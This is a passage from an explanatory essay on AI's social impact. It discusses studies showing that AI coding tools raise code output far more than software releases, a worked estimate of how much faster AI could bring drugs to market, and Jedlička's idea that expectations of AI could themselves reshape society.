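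Programming has changed much faster. Simone Daniotti and colleagues analysed more than 30 million contributions from about 160,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people share and develop code. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports their finding that by the end of 2024, AI had helped to write around a third of new software functions in the United States. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones.

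*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether that extra code reaches users. It covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, combining public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. It compares each person who started using a tool with a similarly active person in the same week one year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete an assigned task alone.

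| Output | After adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose from 1 to 2.8, which is the 180% increase in coding activity that people usually quote, but releases rose by only 30%. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and the agents that work alongside people raised them by 20%. Compounded, these gains come to about 32%, so the agents that work alone seem to have added almost nothing to releases, though they added a good deal of code.

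Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. People still have to review code, combine it and decide when to release it, and they haven't become 17 times as fast. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so one can hardly replace the other. If the two start out equally important at some stage of the work, doubling the AI's output would raise that stage's output by about 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

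They also counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number rose from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share never gained even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data can't show which explanation is right.

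The study wasn't randomised, so some people may have started using an AI tool because they were about to begin a big project. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and applied the same method to coding tools without AI. They had no good measure of quality and no data on software that companies write for internal use. The lack of internal data matters for the tipping-point scenario because an AI laboratory's most important programs are internal. A research tool for fifty colleagues doesn't need an app store or a marketing campaign, so the gains there could be larger than 30%.

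### Applying the figures to stronger AI

The estimated elasticity of 0.25 applies when people review the code. If a later system could review and release code as reliably as a good team, people would no longer be needed for those steps, and the estimate would no longer apply. Demirer and colleagues say much depends on whether future tools write code that needs less review or take over later stages themselves.

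The figures are therefore good evidence against predicting social change directly from a benchmark or the amount of code AI writes. They show where the obstacles are now, but not how long they will last. A 30% gain in releases in 2026 doesn't rule out a larger gain in 2030, just as the first electric motors were a poor guide to the factories of the 1920s.

The figures also cannot show that the obstacles will be overcome. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier technology has already sped up many of the easy parts of work, so the remaining parts are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. In some fields, productivity gains may even cancel out. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, the court has more to read and neither client is better off.

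To learn more, researchers would have to track which stages done by humans disappear as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They consider such abilities necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

### How fast a new drug could arrive

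Medicine is the usual example of what a tipping point might bring. Faster thinking would speed up some stages of drug development much more than others. The durations below are invented but fairly typical. The third column covers the case where AI does all the thinking instantly and also helps organise the trials.

| Stage | Today | With instant thinking | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
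| Choosing a target and finding a molecule | 3 years | 6 months | Making molecules and testing them on cells |
| Animal tests | 18 months | 1 year | Waiting for slow side effects |
| First human trial, for safety | 1 year | 9 months | Raising the dose step by step |
| Second trial, for signs of benefit | 2 years | 18 months | Recruiting and treating patients |
| Large trial | 3 years | 2.5 years | Following patients long enough |
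| Approval and mass production | 1 year | 6 months | Inspections and preparing a factory |
| Total | 11.5 years | 6.75 years | |

With infinitely fast thinking, this drug arrives about 1.7 times as fast. The first stage shrinks by five-sixths, but the large trial barely changes, because observing a drug's effects on people over two years takes at least two years.

AI could help more by reducing failures. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, without making any trial shorter. Companies could also develop many more drugs at once if they had enough patients, clinics and money. Medicine could then see few new drugs for almost seven years, and then a great many. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of medical progress in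 5 to 10 years would therefore be very hard to meet in five years, and meeting it in ten would depend mostly on projects begun in about the first three.

The covid vaccines show how much the other stages can vary. In January 2020, Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The design was quick partly because scientists had spent years studying related viruses. The remaining eleven months were also extraordinarily fast. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the virus was so common that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

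So some of the delay in the table comes from choices that a government could change. But a government couldn't speed up trials of a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease in the same way, because the disease develops slowly. An AI might one day simulate patients well enough to replace some trials, but regulators would first want to compare its predictions with what happened to real patients, which would take years.

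### When the expectation comes first

So far in this argument, AI crosses a threshold and society then responds. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the order could be reversed. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. They may invest, legislate, protest or fight as if it had already begun.

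In a bank run, a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A belief about AI could likewise help to bring about the predicted outcome, by drawing in money and talented people. It could also prevent that outcome, if frightened voters and governments stopped the research.

Jedlička mainly criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI with little resistance. He thinks history suggests that people are unlikely to be so passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. He imagines future politics dividing between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work or freedom to it. Many of the second group might be skilled professionals, who are often good at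 organising.

Expectations about AI have already encouraged both efforts to govern it and competition to build it. Fisher and Severini recount that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards governing AI globally less than two weeks after prominent researchers and executives warned in May 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction. They also argue that belief in a coming transformation makes companies and countries compete to get there first, which they suggest calling a "competition explosion". Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, partly as a bet on abilities that AI doesn't yet have.

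None of this clearly amounts to a social singularity in Jedlička's sense. He reserves the term for responses strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, and distinguishes it from backlash or regulatory delay. But he doesn't say how to measure that strength, so two people could disagree about whether the same law or strike qualifies. The machine-breakers had little lasting success against the machines, and Jedlička admits that he uses the historical cases as illustrations rather than as proof that AI will follow them. He also admits that the timing is very hard to predict.

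The idea still exposes a gap in the five steps, which treat society as the last thing to change. A forecast of fast change can influence the people who read it, so its accuracy depends partly on what they do. Step 5 could happen without step 3 if enough people reorganised their lives and laws around an explosion that never came. Or step 4 could fail because people found steps 1 to 3 convincing and decided to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave room for this when they call their view of AI as normal technology "as much a prescription as a prediction".
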